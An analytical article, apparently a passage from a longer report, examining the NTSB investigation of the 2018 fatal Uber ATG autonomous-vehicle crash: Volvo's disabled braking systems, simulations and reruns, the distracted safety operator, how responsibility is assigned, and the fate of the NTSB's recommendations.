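Uber's software recognised the danger late and then delayed braking, but the car also had Volvo's braking system and an operator in the driver's seat. Tests and calculations suggest that Volvo's system, revised Uber software or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber ATG's failings as contributing factors.

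### Why Volvo's systems were off

Volvo had given Uber ATG the access it needed to switch off forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) whenever the ADS took over. According to the NTSB, both companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with the ADS. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose between the two systems if both sent braking commands.

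Uber ATG had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority in which circumstances. From then on, FCW and AEB stayed on while the ADS drove.

The shutdown broke no federal standard, because neither function was required equipment. It was separate from the limits on Uber's own braking. The NTSB objected that Uber's ADS did not fully replace the disabled functions. For example, Volvo's AEB would brake to soften an impact, but the ADS would not brake hard for that purpose.

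### Volvo's simulation

Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded. It used the camera footage to create 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, with varying walking speeds and crossing angles. In each one she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated car detected her as a collision risk at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, it avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

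In the 17 simulations that avoided the crash, braking delayed the car long enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its way. Volvo's AEB would have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's ADS detected an emergency. The main difference was that Volvo's system would have braked at once.

The warning alone might have prevented the crash. At 50 metres from the pedestrian, the operator could have taken about 1.4 seconds to start braking as hard as the road allowed and still have stopped in time. The warning would have come about 1.5 seconds before she looked up on her own.

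The simulation's most important weakness is that it assumed ideal sensors. Herzberg wore a dark coat at night, and she appears in the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated detection. The NTSB cautions that visibility was considerably better than the footage suggests, so Volvo's camera might well have detected her sooner. But each tenth of a second of delay would have left about 2 metres less for braking.

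The results also appear to conflict with the system's stated limits. It could respond to pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 43 mph, and could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at about 43.6 mph when AEB would have started, so a cut of 28 to 30 mph would have left an impact speed of about 14 to 16 mph, rather than the speed below 10 mph given in the results. The car was already slowing for the right turn, which may explain part of the difference, but the NTSB does not reconcile the figures.

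These limits do not rule out the 17 successful versions. If AEB had cut the speed by only 28 mph, braking at 0.92 g, the car would have reached Herzberg's path about 1.1 seconds later. In that time she would have walked about 6 feet farther, from about 9 feet into the 13.6-foot lane to just beyond its far edge. The car could therefore plausibly have avoided her, provided that the system still worked slightly above 43 mph.

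Volvo had an interest in showing that its product would have worked. Its simulation also does not show what would have happened if Uber ATG had left Volvo's systems on in March 2018, when Uber ATG's radars still used the same frequencies as Volvo's.

### Tests by outside organisations

Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using a standard 2017 XC90 at the original speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the car had to detect the dummy with real sensors, but the NTSB's report does not give the number of runs or the impact speeds.

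Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, had tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. The car avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). This result supports Volvo's general claim, but the test used a different model at a lower speed.

The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further, writing in a concurring statement that Volvo's system was "better able to detect a pedestrian" that night. The tests do not show this, since Uber's sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, more than twice the distance at which Volvo's simulated system did. Volvo's advantage was in how its system would have responded after detecting her.

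### Uber ATG's rerun of the crash

Uber ATG tested the crash scenario on the September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The system would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, with the car still at least 75 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 40 metres even within the old braking limits.

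The difficulty of this test depends on what data Uber ATG gave the software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the company used the sensor data from the crash, in which case the software had to detect Herzberg from the same measurements as before. The final report describes a simulation of the surroundings and her known positions, which could have given the software cleaner data.

Uber's engineers also had months to work on a crash whose outcome they knew. Their success shows that better software could have handled this case, but not how reliably it would recognise other pedestrians or how often it would brake unnecessarily. It also does not show which change mattered most. The new version labelled Herzberg correctly, so the rerun did not test whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough if the labels had kept changing.

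### What an attentive operator could have done

When the ADS first detected Herzberg, the car was at the end of a curve and had not yet emerged from under a highway overpass. Drivers usually watch their own lane in a curve, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive operator might not have noticed her then. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight road and she had just entered the lane next to the car's, where a driver would normally look.

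The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. The operator would have had 3.5 seconds if counted from the first detection. The NTSB summarises this range as 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

These figures are probably too low. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and needed about 73 feet to stop. That left 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, for the operator to react. The correction strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

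Four days after the crash, Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at the site. An officer in dark clothing stood on the road with a bicycle while another drove the crash car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet. An ordinary driver might not see a pedestrian from that far away, because the test driver was moving slowly and expected to see one. But Herzberg was much closer than 637 feet when the car reached the straight section of road.

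While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the first lap, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Provider records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

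### How Uber ATG supervised its operators

Uber ATG prohibited operators from using phones and had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Its policy was to dismiss them all, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

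About five months before the crash, Uber ATG combined the two operators' jobs into one. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. The NTSB said the remaining operator then had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might also have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road.

The NTSB connects the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system poorly once they expect it to work. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Complacency explains drifting attention better than it explains a decision to play a television show, but it may help explain why, after 73 trips on the route, she felt safe doing so.

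When testing resumed, Uber ATG again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

### The argument about safety redundancy

The NTSB reasoned that because Uber's software was experimental, its developers had to expect it to fail. The danger to the public therefore depended on what safety redundancies, or separate safeguards, could prevent a crash when it did.

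Uber ATG had weakened several of these safeguards by switching off Volvo's systems, limiting its own emergency braking and removing the second operator. Each decision had a practical reason, but each made the company more dependent on the remaining operator. It then did little to check that she was watching the road.

For this argument to hold, Uber ATG only had to expect that the software would sometimes miss a pedestrian, not foresee the exact sequence of changing labels and wrong forecasts.

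### The probable cause and its critics

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber ATG: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path in its statement of probable cause.

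The NTSB does not explain this order, but its findings suggest a reason. The operator's job was to catch the mistakes everyone expected the software to make. She probably had time to catch this one, and she was breaking an important rule.

However, the same reasoning applies to other failures. The crash probably wouldn't have happened if the operator had been paying attention, but better prediction rules or a working version of Volvo's AEB would probably have prevented it too. The NTSB also says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Uber ATG made a foreseeable mistake months before the crash, when it began relying on one rarely checked operator.

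In his statement, Landsberg supported the NTSB's conclusions and called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He criticised the operator for using her phone, but he also accused Uber ATG of complacency for removing the second person from the car when testing was going well. He held Herzberg partly responsible too, while acknowledging that some people would see this as blaming the victim.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the crash to examine how a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for system outputs they did not create. They distinguish between causing harm, having a duty to prevent it, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it. The ADS, for example, helped cause the crash but cannot deserve blame because it is not a moral agent. They still consider the operator blameworthy for not watching the road, but argue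 that failures by others had increased the burden on her.

Ryan and colleagues' treatment of Uber ATG is less convincing. They hold the company morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because pressure to deliver may have made that failure not fully voluntary. Commercial pressure seems a weak excuse for a company that could have delayed its tests. They acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective.

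The operator's inattention was a serious failure, but Uber ATG's decisions seem at least as important, because they would have affected every car it tested. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to the company, regulators and a regulators' association, which is consistent with this view.

### The legal outcome

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2019, prosecutors said Uber ATG was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when an automated driving system causes harm. The operator was the only party convicted, but this does not mean a court weighed her responsibility against Uber's.

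### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days. The table gives the status of the recommendations according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which gives the closing dates.

| Number | Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
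|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments, including how developers keep operators attentive | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require developers to apply to test and to submit a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
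| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish setting up a company-wide system for managing safety | Closed April 2024 |

Another developer has since acquired Uber ATG. The NTSB does not say on these pages whether it closed the last two recommendations because the recipients had carried them out.

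NHTSA (2020) declined in March to make the assessments mandatory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary reports were the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The NTSB had accepted that some abilities, such as perception, are hard to measure, but thought NHTSA could still judge a company's safeguards as a whole. By the time of the NTSB's final report, only 16 developers had submitted a voluntary assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

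In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) also noted that NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but that in a test vehicle it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. Arizona required a written statement from companies testing empty cars, but not from those with an operator inside, so Uber ATG did not have to explain how it would keep its operators attentive.

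Pennsylvania took a stricter approach after the crash. In its 2018 guidance, the state asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training, although applying for a permit remained voluntary.

As of April 2026, there were still no federal requirements for managing risk during tests on public roads. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking to seek public comment on how to assess automated vehicles' safety. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the government has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. These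 plans mainly concern the vehicles' performance and equipment, whereas the NTSB had asked for scrutiny of how companies run their tests.
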